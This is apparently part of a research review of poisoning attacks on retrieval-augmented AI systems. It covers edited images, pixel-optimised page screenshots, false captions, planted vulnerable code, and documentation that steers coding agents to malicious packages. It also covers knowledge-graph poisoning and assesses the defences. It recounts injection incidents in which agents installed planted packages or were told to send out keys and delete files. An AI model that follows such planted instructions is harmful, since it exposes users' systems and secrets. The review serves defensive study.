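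The main test used 1,000 InfoSeek questions, with three planted pictures and three retrieved records per question. The table gives averages over four answering models, with a language model judging the answers.

| Retriever | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniIR | 40.6% | 20.3% | 85.1% |
| SigLIP | 36.8% | 27.2% | 65.9% |
| CLIP | 26.7% | 19.4% | 74.0% |

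Without retrieval, the same models answered 21.2% of the questions correctly. With UniIR and CLIP, the attack therefore cancelled the benefit of retrieval but did little further harm.

The success rates look much worse because they cover only the questions that a model got wrong without retrieval and right with it, between 44 and 262 of the 1,000. They also don't count answers that change from wrong to right. A second version of the attack reuses three pictures for a whole category of questions. With SigLIP and the answering model Qwen2.5-VL, it had a success rate of 53.5%, yet overall accuracy rose slightly, from 41.2% to 41.5%, so much of that success rate may be ordinary variation in the answers.

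The attacker also has to fill most of the top search results. When SigLIP compared only images, a single planted picture reached the top three for every question, but the attack succeeded only 22.8% of the time. With three planted pictures, it succeeded 95.2% of the time, so one surviving genuine record is often enough for a correct answer.

### Editing what the picture shows

The Vis-Poison attack by Liang, Chen and colleagues plants a false claim in an image. For example, if the question is how many toes a rooster has, the attacker edits the feet in a genuine photograph of a rooster. A vision-language model writes the editing instruction, an image editor carries it out, and the vision-language model checks whether the result supports the wrong answer. Because the rest of the picture is unchanged, the edited image still matches the question, and an automatic caption will probably mention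 the rooster but not its toes.

This can work even when a model already knows the correct answer. When six models received the edited picture, they gave the attacker's answer to an average of 62% of the questions they had answered correctly without a picture. Colour changes worked best, at 87% across all questions, while changes to the number of objects worked 58% of the time.

These figures exclude the roughly one in four edits that failed the check. The genuine photograph also seems to have been missing from the collection, so the edited one competed only with unrelated pictures, up to 30,000 of them. Giving the models three pictures instead of one lowered the success rate from 71% to 63%, but the two extra pictures were probably irrelevant.

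Editing a picture also cannot falsify a fact that the picture doesn't show, such as when a building was built. Ju and colleagues classed 801 of their 1,000 questions as being about such facts. An attacker can use FAIRP on those questions, but cannot choose which wrong answer the model gives.

### Searching pictures of pages

Extracting text from a PDF can lose charts, tables and layout. Visual document retrieval avoids this by indexing a picture of each page. ColPali, a well-known retriever of this kind, turns each page into many vectors without extracting any text, as *DocPC* (2026) explains. It also turns the question into one vector per token and calculates

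score = sum, over the question's tokens, of the highest similarity to any vector from the page

If a question has two tokens and their best matches on a page score 0.9 and 0.7, the page scores 1.6, even if the rest of it is irrelevant. Other retrievers, such as DSE and GME, use a single vector per page. A vision-language model then reads the retrieved page as an image, so an attacker can try to meet both the retrieval and generation conditions by changing pixels.

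Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, planted a single altered page in each of two collections, one of 1,000 pages about artificial intelligence and one of 1,538 pages from restaurants' sustainability reports. They started from an irrelevant page and adjusted it to minimize

loss = 2 × retrieval loss + generation loss

The retrieval loss falls as the page moves closer to the target questions and further from others. The generation loss falls as the answering model becomes more likely to give the attacker's reply. Pixels could change by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, or about 3%.

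One version of the attack tries to make the model give a false answer to a single question. Another tries to make it answer every question with "I will not reply to you!" The table shows how often the planted page ranked first when the attacker had full access to the models. The ranges cover three answering models.

| Retriever | One question, AI pages | One question, restaurant reports | All questions, AI pages | All questions, restaurant reports |
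|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 100% | 90–98% | 71–73% |
| ColPali | 40–60% | 100% | 0% | 4–5% |
| GME | 60–80% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The one-question figures for the AI pages come from five starting pages and one question, so 60% means three attempts out of five.

ColPali and GME resisted only the attack on all questions. The protection came from retrieval, since most answering models gave the attacker's reply almost word for word when the researchers gave them the planted page directly. CLIP is more exposed because it has a separate text cluster, which the other two retrievers lack and which the global attack also exploited. ColPali's use of the highest similarity in scoring also helps. When the researchers used the average instead, the planted page ranked first for 25% of questions.

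An attacker can succeed more often by altering the image more visibly. Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025), in *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks*, allowed larger changes and optimized one page against about 30,000 questions. In a collection of 1.2 million Wikipedia screenshots, that page reached ColPali's top ten for 26% of new questions and DSE's for 42%, though it ranked first for only 10% and 12%. They report that equivalent attacks on text retrievers were less successful. This is probably because an attacker can adjust pixels gradually but must replace whole words.

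When Zhuang and colleagues targeted groups of ten similar questions, the altered page ranked first every time with both retrievers. In a smaller test, changing only a narrow border around the page put it in the top five for all the target questions.

Attacks work less well when the attacker has no access to the models. Pages that Shereen and colleagues optimized for one set of models never reached the top five results in a system built from different models. They also used image generators to draw a suitable page for one question. Gemini's pictures ranked first in 60–100% of attempts but had little effect on the answer. GPT-5's ranked first in 20–40% but brought the answer closer to the attacker's. The researchers attribute this partial success to readable text in the pictures.

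They tried three defences against the attacker with full access:

- Retrieving five pages instead of one stopped the original attacks. An attacker who prepared for five pages regained part of the effect with CLIP, but not with ColPali or GME.
- A second vision-language model judged whether the page and the answer were relevant and whether they agreed. Two of the three judges passed at most 3% of attacks on average. When the attacker optimized the page against a particular judge, that judge passed 79–100%.
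- Rewording the question made little difference, except that ColPali ranked the page first less often in the one-question attack.

Pages optimized against one judge did not fool the others, so Shereen and colleagues seem too pessimistic in concluding that a judge does not make the system more robust. A judge that the attacker cannot identify might work well, but the researchers don't report how many ordinary answers the judges would reject.

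### False descriptions stored as metadata

The attack by Edemacu and Shokri changes the metadata stored alongside a picture, meaning its captions, alt text, tags or descriptions. It doesn't use EXIF, the metadata stored inside many image files. *Self-Supervised AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) describes EXIF as recording the camera model, exposure, location and time.

This attacker controls text that the retriever includes in the weighted score and the answering model reads as evidence. Such access is plausible in a shop or news archive where staff control the pictures but other people can edit the descriptions. In one example, the question is what style of earrings the singer P. Susheela is wearing, and the attacker plants the answer "studs" in a caption.

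Edemacu and Shokri planted one false caption per question. These are the results with LLaVA as the answering model.

| Retriever and test set | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attack | False caption retrieved | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, MMQA | 59.6% | 41.3% | 40.4% | 40.1% |
| SigLIP, MMQA | 37.8% | 11.3% | 86.5% | 73.3% |
| CLIP, WebQA | 38.3% | 7.9% | 89.1% | 52.4% |
| SigLIP, WebQA | 34.0% | 29.5% | 11.4% | 24.2% |

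The paper's headline figure of 91% comes from a test on MMQA with SigLIP as the retriever and a different answering model, BLIP-2. Even without an attack, SigLIP found the genuine picture for only 15% of those questions, so the false caption had little competition.

The success rates are also hard to trust. An attack counts as successful if the model's answer appears anywhere in the planted caption, which can happen by chance. In the last row, the reported success rate is twice the rate at which the system retrieved the planted caption. The drops in accuracy are better evidence, especially with CLIP on WebQA, where accuracy fell to 8% even though the system still retrieved a genuine picture for 53% of questions.

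The CLIP result on MMQA conflicts with Ha and colleagues' earlier finding that false captions on genuine pictures hardly affected LLaVA's answers. Both teams used the same retriever and answering model. The results may differ because of the questions or the captions, which Edemacu and Shokri's prompt required to sound factual and authoritative.

### What a reviewer would see, and which checks could help

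None of these researchers asked people to look for the poison, so the second column is a judgment based on how each attack works.

| Attack | What a reviewer would see | Most promising check |
|---|---|---|
| FAIRP | A slightly altered picture with an accurate caption | Whether the record is relevant to the question |
| Vis-Poison | A natural photograph with one wrong detail | Other photographs of the same subject |
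| Altered page | A normal page, perhaps blurred or with an odd border | Whether the page's text supports the answer |
| False description | A genuine picture with a plausible false sentence | The picture, or an outside source |

FAIRP is the hardest to catch at upload because neither the picture nor the caption is false. The record looks wrong only when it is retrieved for an unrelated question. A system could retrieve extra records and have a model discard the irrelevant ones. Ju and colleagues recommend this kind of check but did not test it.

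Re-encoding pictures, which may disturb carefully chosen pixel values, did little against FAIRP. Of 100 attacks that had succeeded, 93 still worked after JPEG compression, 95 after blurring, 96 after slight cropping, and 74 after the pictures were shrunk by 10% and enlarged again. Shereen and colleagues did not test compression on their altered pages, where it might do more because the pixel changes were small. Re-encoding cannot repair an edited photograph or a false description, because the falsehood doesn't depend on exact pixel values.

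Automatic checks also missed most edited photographs. Liang, Chen and colleagues found that a forgery detector flagged 4% of them. When they applied their text checks described earlier to automatic captions of the photographs, the checks blocked 23%.

Text recognition should help most with pages whose pixels were altered to influence the models, because the legible text stays the same. If the answer doesn't appear in the extracted text, the operator has reason to distrust it, although a correct answer taken from a chart would raise the same suspicion. The check wouldn't stop a page with the false claim printed on it, like the ones from GPT-5, but the operator could fact-check that claim like any other text.

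Deleting EXIF data would stop none of these attacks. Replacing the stored descriptions with newly generated ones should remove the false text that Edemacu and Shokri plant, though they did not test this. It would also remove the names, dates and places that descriptions often contain and that no model could work out from the picture.

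## Malicious code in retrieval for code generation

Unlike a planted caption or edited photograph, planted code can mislead a model without stating or showing anything false, because a model that writes programs mostly imitates its examples instead of reporting their content.

Retrieval-augmented code generation works much like plain text RAG. A developer describes a task, and the retriever compares the description with stored snippets or pages of documentation, either by comparing embeddings or by counting shared words. The system puts the best matches in the prompt as examples, and the model writes new code. Operators often build these collections from public repositories and programming forums, where an attacker can publish a snippet with a security flaw or documentation that recommends a harmful package.

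### Why functional tests miss the flaw

A functional test gives a program ordinary input and checks the output. A function that lets users download log files passes if it returns the right log, even if it never checks that the requested file is in the log folder. Without that check, an outsider could request other files on the server. The flaw shows only when somebody supplies input that the developer did not expect. Lin and colleagues point out that the attacker wants the code to work, because a developer would throw away broken code and the flaw with it.

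Security researchers classify such flaws with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of weakness types that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. The flaw in the download function is path traversal, or CWE-22. SQL injection is CWE-89. CWE numbers are different from CVE numbers, which identify individual publicly reported vulnerabilities in particular products.

### The effect of one planted example

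Lin and colleagues used 12,053 functions from real C, C++, Java and Python projects, each with a vulnerable and a fixed version. They built the retrieval collection from the fixed versions, took the poison from the vulnerable ones, and used descriptions of the functions as developers' requests.

The researchers tested two attackers. One knows the request and plants the vulnerable functions that match it most closely. The other sees only the code collection, so it groups similar functions, picks the most typical ones in each group and plants the closest vulnerable match for each. Neither knows which retriever the system uses. They tried JINA, which compares embeddings, and BM25, which ranks code by the words it shares with the request.

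Static analysis, in which software examines code without running it, was difficult here because isolated functions are hard to compile, so the researchers used a language model to judge the code instead. The model first used known vulnerabilities and their fixes to work out how each flaw arises, then checked the generated code for the same pattern. As noted earlier, it was wrong about a fifth of the time.

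The table shows the share of generated code that the judge considered vulnerable when the attacker knew the request and the model received one example.

| Model | JINA, no poison | JINA, one planted | JINA, nine planted | BM25, no poison | BM25, one planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 42% | 47% | 27% | 30% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18% | 34% | 37% | 22% | 28% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 29% | 48% | 53% | 27% | 33% |
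| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 25% | 44% | 50% | 28% | 33% |

With JINA as the retriever, the share of CodeLlama's code that was vulnerable rose from 29% to 48%. This understates the effect of a planted example that reaches the model, because JINA retrieved one for only 38% of requests. If the share stayed at 29% for the other requests, about 79% of the code CodeLlama wrote from a planted example was vulnerable.

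BM25 seems safer mainly because it is a poor retriever. It ranked the right function first for 14% of requests, compared with 79% for JINA, and retrieved a planted example for only 5%. Those retrievals could have raised the vulnerability rate by at most five points, but the rates for CodeLlama and Llama 3 rose by six. Some of the increase must come from variation in the generated code or the judge's errors, so small differences in this table mean little.

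The set-up favours the attacker in one respect, because the collection contained the fixed version of the function that the developer requested, and the closest poisoned code was probably often the vulnerable version of that function. Real developers seldom ask for a function that already exists in the collection. The evidence that the poisoned output still works is also indirect, because the researchers did not run it. They measured its similarity to the fixed function, and that similarity barely changed under attack.

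The attacker who could not see the requests had to plant far more functions. CodeLlama's rate with JINA was 36% when planted functions equaled 20% of the collection, or about 2,400, and 52% when there was one for every genuine function. Lin and colleagues conclude that hiding requests makes poisoning much harder, which is true for an attacker who cares about one particular request. But the attacker who could see the requests also needed a planted function for each one, so attacking all 12,053 would take about as many planted functions either way, and the success rates were similar.

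Models copied some weaknesses more often than others. When the retrieved examples included vulnerable code, the four models wrote vulnerable code 79% of the time for cross-site request forgery, in which one website makes a visitor's browser perform an unwanted action on another. The figure was 36% for unrestricted file uploads.

### Building a snippet for one task

An attacker who relies on existing vulnerable code may not find any that fits the task. *CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) describes an attacker who starts with a safe function for a task that developers are likely to request, then adds a chosen weakness. In the paper's version of the log-download function, the attacker replaces the check on the file's location with a step that only trims spaces, and adds a comment falsely stating that the code validates all file paths. The attacker can do this without access to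 the target system.

The researchers made 85 such functions covering ten CWE types, writing 65 in Java by hand and producing 20 in C with a language model's help. They added these to a pool of 12,053 fixed functions from the dataset that Lin and colleagues had used. Each planted function had one matching request, and the model received the three best results. An attack succeeded if these results included the planted function and the generated code contained the chosen weakness, which is a stricter test than looking for any vulnerability. Another language model, GLM-5.1, judged whether the weakness was present.

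The system retrieved the planted function for all 85 requests. The attack succeeded 93% of the time with Code Llama and 80% with both Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. In a control run with harmless counterparts in place of the planted functions, Code Llama still produced the chosen weakness for 25 of the 85 requests (29%), so the poison seems to account for about 54 of the 79 weaknesses it produced under attack.

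| Weakness type | Code Llama, harmless | Code Llama, attack | Qwen, attack | DeepSeek, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation (C) | 0/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 4/10 |
| Access outside a memory buffer (C) | 1/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Buffer overflow (C) | 0/5 | 5/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| Path traversal (Java) | 5/10 | 10/10 | 7/10 | 10/10 |
| Operating-system command injection (Java) | 3/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
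| Cross-site scripting (Java) | 6/10 | 10/10 | 6/10 | 9/10 |
| SQL injection (Java) | 2/10 | 9/10 | 7/10 | 7/10 |
| Code injection (Java) | 1/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Unsafe deserialization (Java) | 3/10 | 5/10 | 5/10 | 5/10 |
| Server-side request forgery (Java) | 4/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |

The poison's effect is clearest for code injection and the C weaknesses, which Code Llama rarely produced from harmless examples. For cross-site scripting, in which a web page displays a visitor's input as if it were the site's own code, Code Llama's control rate was already 60%. Qwen's rate under attack was also 60%, so the poison may not have affected Qwen, but the researchers ran the control only on Code Llama. Unsafe deserialization, or rebuilding program objects from untrusted data, was the hardest weakness to spread. Gadey and colleagues suggest that the models often switched to a safer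 method.

The control also has a flaw. In the paper's examples, the planted function differs from the safe original by about one line. If this were true of all 85, output that resembled one version would resemble the other almost as closely. But on a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen's output had an average similarity of 0.59 to the planted functions and only 0.17 to the originals. Many planted functions therefore probably differ from their originals by much more than the vulnerability. The originals may also have fitted the requests less well, which would make Code Llama's output depend more on its training.

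Removing the false safety comments reduced the number of successful attacks only from 79 to 77, and rewording the requests reduced it to 78. Changing the judge had a much larger effect. The success rate rose from 80% to 100% when DeepSeek-Coder-V2 judged the same Qwen outputs.

Both studies used small or older models. In the graph-database tests described earlier, newer models mostly rejected unsafe code examples because they detected the danger. The leading models of late 2026 may therefore copy planted flaws less often.

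### Documentation that recommends a harmful package

Most programs rely on packages, which developers install from registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, where almost anyone can publish. *ImportSnare* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) describes an attacker who publishes a package with a name similar to a popular one and plants documentation directing developers to it. The generated code may contain no flaw, because the harmful code is in the package.

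Each planted document is an ordinary code example with two additions. A short, meaningless string makes the document more similar to typical questions, and a comment presents the attacker's package as a safer choice. The attacker doesn't know what developers will ask, but prepares the documents using a large set of similar questions. An attack counts as successful only if the generated code imports the package.

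The results varied widely, as this selection shows.

| Genuine package and planted name | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib, *matplotlib_safe* (Python) | 68% | 10% | 27% | 26% |
| requests, *requstss* (Python) | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| seaborn, *malware_seaborn* (Python) | 53% | 47% | 53% | 27% |
| scraper, *rsscraper* (Rust) | 63% | 67% | 65% | 96% |
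| moment, *tn-moment* (JavaScript) | 9% | 12% | 5% | 14% |

Ye and colleagues summarise their success rate as over 50% for popular libraries such as matplotlib, but only one of the six models they targeted, GPT-4o-mini, exceeded 50% for matplotlib. GPT-4 Turbo, which the table leaves out, imported the planted package 3% of the time.

Misspelled package names, a common way to fool people, worked poorly, probably because the models corrected the spelling. But the models often imported a package with "malware" in its name. The rates for that package are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests there were only 15 test questions, so they are rough estimates.

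The planted documents for matplotlib made up 0.15% of the collection but filled about seven of the ten retrieved places. This advantage depended partly on the retriever. For the pandas package, GPT-4o-mini imported the planted name 36% of the time with the retriever the attacker had prepared for, and 30%, 15% and 1% with three others.

Poisoning documentation differs from registering package names that models invent. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker who discovers which names they tend to invent can publish a harmful package under one of them and wait for someone to install it. An attacker who poisons documentation chooses the name and lets the retriever deliver it. This "cuts out the hallucination step", as The Register puts it in a passage quoted in Briefly's *Documentation can contain malicious instructions for agents*, so even a model that never invents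 package names is exposed.

### Demonstrations and incidents

In 2025, Ye and colleagues knew of no real attack of this kind. Since then, researchers have shown that coding agents in everyday use will install packages named in documentation.

Context Hub, a service launched by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, supplies coding agents with up-to-date documentation that outside contributors can submit. The developer Mickey Shmueli submitted pages that named fake packages. According to daily.dev's *Documentation can contain malicious instructions for agents*, the pages misled Anthropic's small Haiku model every time and the mid-sized Sonnet 53% of the time, and only the large Opus reliably avoided the fake packages. SC Media quotes Shmueli as saying he found no evidence of automated scanning for package names in submitted pages. This was a demonstration without victims, but it suggests that stronger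 models are harder to mislead.

An attacker could also exploit genuine documentation, without planting a false document, by registering unclaimed package or domain names that it mentions. Many companies publish documentation for AI agents in a file called *llms.txt*. *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install* (Heaton, 2026) describes how the researcher Alon Hertz searched 6,214 company domains and found 8,265 such files. In 120 of them, the documentation named packages or domains that nobody had registered. Hertz registered some of the names and published harmless packages that reported back when someone installed them. The first report came from a Fortune 500 company in under an hour, and dozens followed. The software installing the packages included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

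The closest case to a real attack dates from October 2026. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, reports that the company Forever Security found a planted file in a customer's Downloads folder. The file contained instructions for a coding agent to install a package already known to be malicious. The company says it stopped the agent before any code ran, but it could not determine how the file got there. This was prompt injection through a local file and did not involve searching a collection, the step that ImportSnare exploits.

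Other documentation services can carry planted instructions. In Context7, an attacker could register a library and add custom rules, which the service delivered alongside genuine documentation. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* describes a test that used such rules to instruct an assistant to send files containing passwords and keys to the attacker and then delete local files. Checking package names would not have prevented this, because the instructions didn't need a package.

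### Scanning the collection

An operator can run static analysis on the whole collection before indexing it. This doesn't slow down individual requests, and it can catch accidental flaws as well as planted ones. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Give LLMs a Security Course*, found that in a widely used code collection, 684 of 841 Java functions that generate random numbers used a method too predictable for security purposes.

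Neither poisoning study tested this defence, so its effect on the planted functions is unknown. If a scanner caught 80% of the 85 planted functions in CodePoisonRAG and wrongly flagged 5% of the safe ones, it would remove 68 planted functions and 603 safe ones. Losing 603 true facts could leave a knowledge graph unable to answer many questions, but a model can usually write a function without an example. An operator can therefore use a stricter scanner for code than for facts. The 17 planted functions it missed would still work, because each targets its own request.

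Scanners are best at finding known patterns, such as a call that copies text without checking its length. They are worse at detecting that something is missing, such as a check that the user has permission to see a record. An isolated function also doesn't show whether another part of the program has already checked the input.

Another possible defense is to change how the retriever selects examples. In their poisoning study, Lin and colleagues suggest using the second-closest example or choosing at random from several close ones, so that a single planted function is less likely to reach the model. They did not test this, and an attacker could respond by planting more copies.

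### Adding security advice to the prompt

The *Give LLMs a Security Course* paper, by largely the same team, introduces CodeGuarder, which leaves the poison in the collection and gives the model security advice. It works in four steps:

1. Before any requests arrive, a language model studies thousands of past vulnerabilities. For each, it records what the code was meant to do, what caused the flaw and how developers fixed it.
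2. When a developer makes a request, the system splits it into smaller tasks, such as allocating memory or copying text.
3. It retrieves advice for each task and ranks the tasks by how often models make the related mistakes.
4. It adds the advice for the five riskiest tasks to the prompt, alongside the usual code examples.

The researchers measured security with a rule-based scanner. About 96% of the code it flags is insecure, but this figure doesn't measure how much insecure code the scanner misses. The table gives the share of generated code that passed the scan, averaged over four models and four programming languages.

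| Collection | Without CodeGuarder | With CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| No poison | 60.8% | 73.1% |
| Five planted examples for each known request | 50.6% | 66.5% |
| Planted examples equal to 10% of the collection, requests hidden | 60.1% | 73.2% |

With the defence, the system produced more secure code from a poisoned collection than it had from a clean one without the defence. However, a third of the code still failed the scan. The results with hidden requests are weak evidence about resistance to poisoning, because that attack lowered security by less than one point even without the defence.

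Gadey and colleagues tested CodeGuarder against their own attack. CodeGuarder reduced the attack's success rate from 80% to 40% with Qwen, from 80% to 60% with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and from 93% to 71% with Code Llama. The average time per request rose from 5.2 to 9.2 seconds. CodeGuarder rarely kept the planted functions out of the prompt, so the model usually received both an unsafe example and advice against it.

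The defence works much better against some weaknesses than others. In the original tests with DeepSeek-V3, it prevented on average 89% of memory-buffer errors but only 8% of path traversal flaws and 5% of cross-site scripting flaws, although there were only 13 cross-site scripting cases. It was also weak against these two flaws in the CodePoisonRAG tests with Code Llama, where the attack still succeeded for 8 of 10 path traversal requests and 9 of 10 cross-site scripting requests.

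### Package lists and review of the output

An allow-list of approved packages should stop most of the ImportSnare attack if the operator enforces it at installation. Checking the documentation during indexing is less reliable. Ye and colleagues note that an attacker can plant a package's name in the documentation first and publish the package later, so the check might find nothing malicious. The unregistered names in the *llms.txt* files carry the same risk.

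Ye and colleagues worry that strict allow-lists would push developers further towards a few popular packages, which models already tend to suggest. In 100 attempts to complete a line importing a machine-learning package, DeepSeek-V3 suggested scikit-learn every time. A company could reduce this problem by letting developers request additions and having someone review them. An allow-list also offers no protection if an attacker takes over an approved package.

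Scanning the generated code wouldn't replace the list. Ye and colleagues compared code generated from clean and poisoned documentation using three standard tools for finding security problems, errors and poor style. They found no significant difference, because importing a harmful package looks the same as importing a safe one. DeepSeek-V3 was better at spotting suspicious content when it checked the full prompt rather than the answer, but it still missed many attacks.

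Reviewing the output is a more promising way to catch flaws in the generated code itself. Models write vulnerable code even without poisoning, so a careful developer needs this review anyway. The reviewer looks for the same weaknesses whatever their source and, unlike someone who scans the collection, can see the code in the program that will use it. But review takes time, and coding agents are useful partly because they do work that nobody checks line by line. The agents that installed Hertz's packages evidently did so without effective review.

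### Is code the easiest source to defend?

Code is easier to check than the other sources because much of the evidence is in the code itself. A reviewer can find out whether a function checks a file's location by reading the function and the code that calls it, whereas checking whether Marie Curie studied in Vienna requires reliable records about her life. Package names are even easier to check, since software can compare them with a list.

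This probably makes harmful packages the easiest threat in this field to block. A company that already controls which packages its developers install only needs to apply the same control to its agents.

It is harder to say the same of planted weaknesses. Whether code is secure depends on how the program will use it, and automatic judges disagree even about isolated functions, as the gap between 80% and 100% on identical outputs shows. Functional tests, which developers run most often, mostly miss these flaws. The CodePoisonRAG attack still succeeded on 40–71% of requests with CodeGuarder in place, and rewording the requests made almost no difference. Stronger combinations exist, such as scanning the collection and then reviewing the output, but nobody seems to have tested them against an attacker who selects weaknesses that scanners miss.

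## Are structured sources harder or easier to poison than text?

Structured sources would be harder to poison than text if outsiders had more trouble writing to them, if the structuring process discarded planted material, or if structure allowed checks that prose does not. They would be more rewarding to attack if a falsehood that got in affected more answers. None of these four conditions holds for every kind of source.

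| Source | Harder to write to | Discards planted material | One falsehood affects more answers | Allows extra checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing knowledge graph | Only if the operator restricts editing | No | Plausible but unmeasured | Yes, against implausible facts |
| Graph extracted from text | No | Often | Yes, where answers share a fact | Partly |
| Image-text pairs | No | Only if the operator replaces the captions | Rarely | Partly, by comparing picture and text |
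| Code | No | No | Rarely for a function, more often for a package | Yes, especially for package names |

### Who can write to the source

A source's permissions determine whether outsiders can write to it, whatever its structure. Anyone can edit Wikidata, while a company may accept plain text documents only from its own staff. Freebase is hard to poison because Google closed it to edits, and a text archive with the same restriction would be just as hard to poison.

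In GraphRAG, an attacker who can add text doesn't need access to the graph and can just wait for the next rebuild. An agent's shared memory can be easier to write to than most document collections, since sending a message may be enough. The public can also upload captioned pictures to many websites and publish code in open repositories.

### The same attacks on text and on graphs

Structuring could discard planted material mainly when a graph is extracted from text. A false triple written directly into a graph skips extraction, and image and code collections usually store what the attacker supplies. Liang and colleagues found that PoisonedRAG was less effective against two graph systems than against plain-text retrieval. Chen and colleagues ran five attacks on both kinds of system, including attacks designed for graphs. The table gives average targeted success rates over their three test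 sets.

| System | PoisonedRAG | KEPo-Single |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text RAG | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 40.1% | 72.2% |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1% | 65.3% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6% | 61.7% |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2% | 50.3% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 10.7% | 31.7% |

The PoisonedRAG column makes graphs look much safer than they are, because an attacker who knows the target uses a graph would choose a different attack. With KEPo-Single, the gap between plain text and GraphRAG's local search shrinks from 40 percentage points to 8, and on MuSiQue it is 2.

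The attacks still succeeded less often on graphs than on plain text with the same questions, in all 75 combinations of five attacks, three test sets and five graph set-ups. The true gap may be wider, since all five attacks averaged between 79.5% and 80.8% on plain text, which suggests that they had reached a ceiling. The strict scoring may have contributed to this ceiling by excluding replies that gave the attacker's answer but also contradicted it.

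The results from Xiao and colleagues are less consistent. On HotpotQA with GPT-4o-mini, LogicPoison succeeded on 92.0% of questions against plain text RAG, 78.4% against GraphRAG, 81.0% against GFM-RAG and 73.6% against HippoRAG 2. Across three test sets and three answering models, LogicPoison did better against plain text RAG than against the graph system in 26 of 27 comparisons.

Those figures count an attack as successful if the correct string is missing from the reply. When a language model judged the replies instead, LogicPoison did better on GraphRAG than on plain text in seven of nine comparisons and tied in one. On HotpotQA, the two success rates were 92.2% and 91.6% with GPT-4o-mini, and 92.0% and 83.8% with Qwen 3 32B. The two scoring methods may give different results because GraphRAG's replies mention the correct name while giving a different answer, which string matching would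 score as a failed attack.

LogicPoison is also a poor test of whether extraction filters out poison, because it rewrites the correct evidence wherever it occurs. PoisonedRAG is a better test because it leaves that evidence in place. In the same experiments, it was more successful against GraphRAG than against plain text in four of nine comparisons, as measured by string matching. Ordinary errors could account for some of these differences.

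Together, the two sets of results show that attacks designed for graphs overcome much of the protection that graphs offer against older attacks. Plain text is still at least as easy to poison as graphs in all of Chen and colleagues' comparisons and in nearly all of the string-matching results for LogicPoison. The main evidence that graphs are easier to poison comes from the judged results.

### Two attacks on one collection of building rules

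The thesis by He compares two attacks on LightRAG, using the same documents, number of planted passages and scoring rule for both. The documents were two UK government documents on building regulations. LightRAG split them into 850 chunks and extracted 12,113 entities and 22,751 relations. DeepSeek's V4 Flash model built the graph, and the updated version that replaced it under the same name answered the questions.

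The researcher wrote 150 questions, 120 of them about numbers such as the minimum width of an escape stair, and split the set in half. Each attack poisoned one half at a time, with five passages per question, and the system answered every question three times.

The text attack used the PoisonedRAG-style passages mentioned earlier, written in the style of a regulation. The graph attack used the adapted GragPoison, which leaves out the question and attaches a competing relation to a shared entity such as hot water.

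Before running any attack, the researcher registered a prediction that the graph attack would succeed more often. It succeeded less often.

| Measure | Text attack | Graph attack |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where the attack succeeded in most runs | 33 of 150 | 22 of 150 |
| Answers with the attacker's value and not the correct one | 22–27% | 17–18% |
| Answers without the correct value | 60–62% | 50–52% |
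| New relations that came only from planted text | 7,186 | 6,416 |

The ranges cover the two halves of the test. The researcher could not construct a graph attack for seven questions, and these count as failures in the first row. Without them, the totals are 31 and 22 out of 143.

This is good evidence against the prediction but weaker evidence that the text attack is better. Only the text attack succeeded on twenty questions, and only the graph attack succeeded on nine. If the two were equally effective, a split at least this favourable to the text attack would occur about 3% of the time. The researcher had planned seven main tests, and correcting for that number lowered the significance threshold to 0.7%, which this result does not meet.

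The comparison also separates text from graph less cleanly than the attacks' names suggest, because both attacks planted ordinary passages, which LightRAG stored as text and used to extend the graph. The text attack added more relations to the graph than the graph attack did, and 428 of the 429 answers under the graph attack cited a planted passage. The experiment therefore compares two ways of writing poisoned passages for a system that uses both text and a graph.

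A later run came closer to isolating the graph's effect. The researcher switched LightRAG to a mode that finds passages by similarity alone and repeated the text attack on half of the questions. Excluding refusals, accuracy on the attacked questions fell from 92% to 71%, so the attack does not need a graph.

In the normal mode, with the same poisoned collection, 60% of answers lacked the correct value, so at most 40% were right. The graph may therefore have made this attack more damaging, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found. The thesis draws no conclusion about the graph's effect, partly because each question was asked only once in the similarity-only run, instead of three times. Asking only once adds noise, but probably not enough to explain a gap of 30 points.

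The text attack also worked better with more planted passages. With one passage per question, 11–16% of answers contained the attacker's value in place of the correct one, compared with 22–27% with five. LightRAG cited the planted passage every time, even when there was only one. Increasing the number to five raised the planted passages' share of cited sources from about 22% to 42%, and LightRAG also cited more genuine sources.

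Several limits make the result hard to generalise. The graph attack left out GragPoison's claim of recency. The same person wrote the questions, designed the attacks and analysed the results. The researcher also indexed collections of 70 and 192 documents but did not run either attack on them, so it is unknown whether more competing text would change the ranking.

### How many answers one falsehood affects

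The best evidence that damage spreads through a graph comes from GragPoison, where each planted relation affected 2.3 to 3.4 of the chosen questions. Damage to questions that nobody targeted is harder to establish. In the thesis, accuracy on such questions was four percentage points lower under the text attack, but the 95% interval ranged from a nine-point loss to a gain of almost one point. Wen and colleagues cut GraphRAG's accuracy from 95% to 50% with small edits to the source text, but they didn't test plain text RAG on the edited documents.

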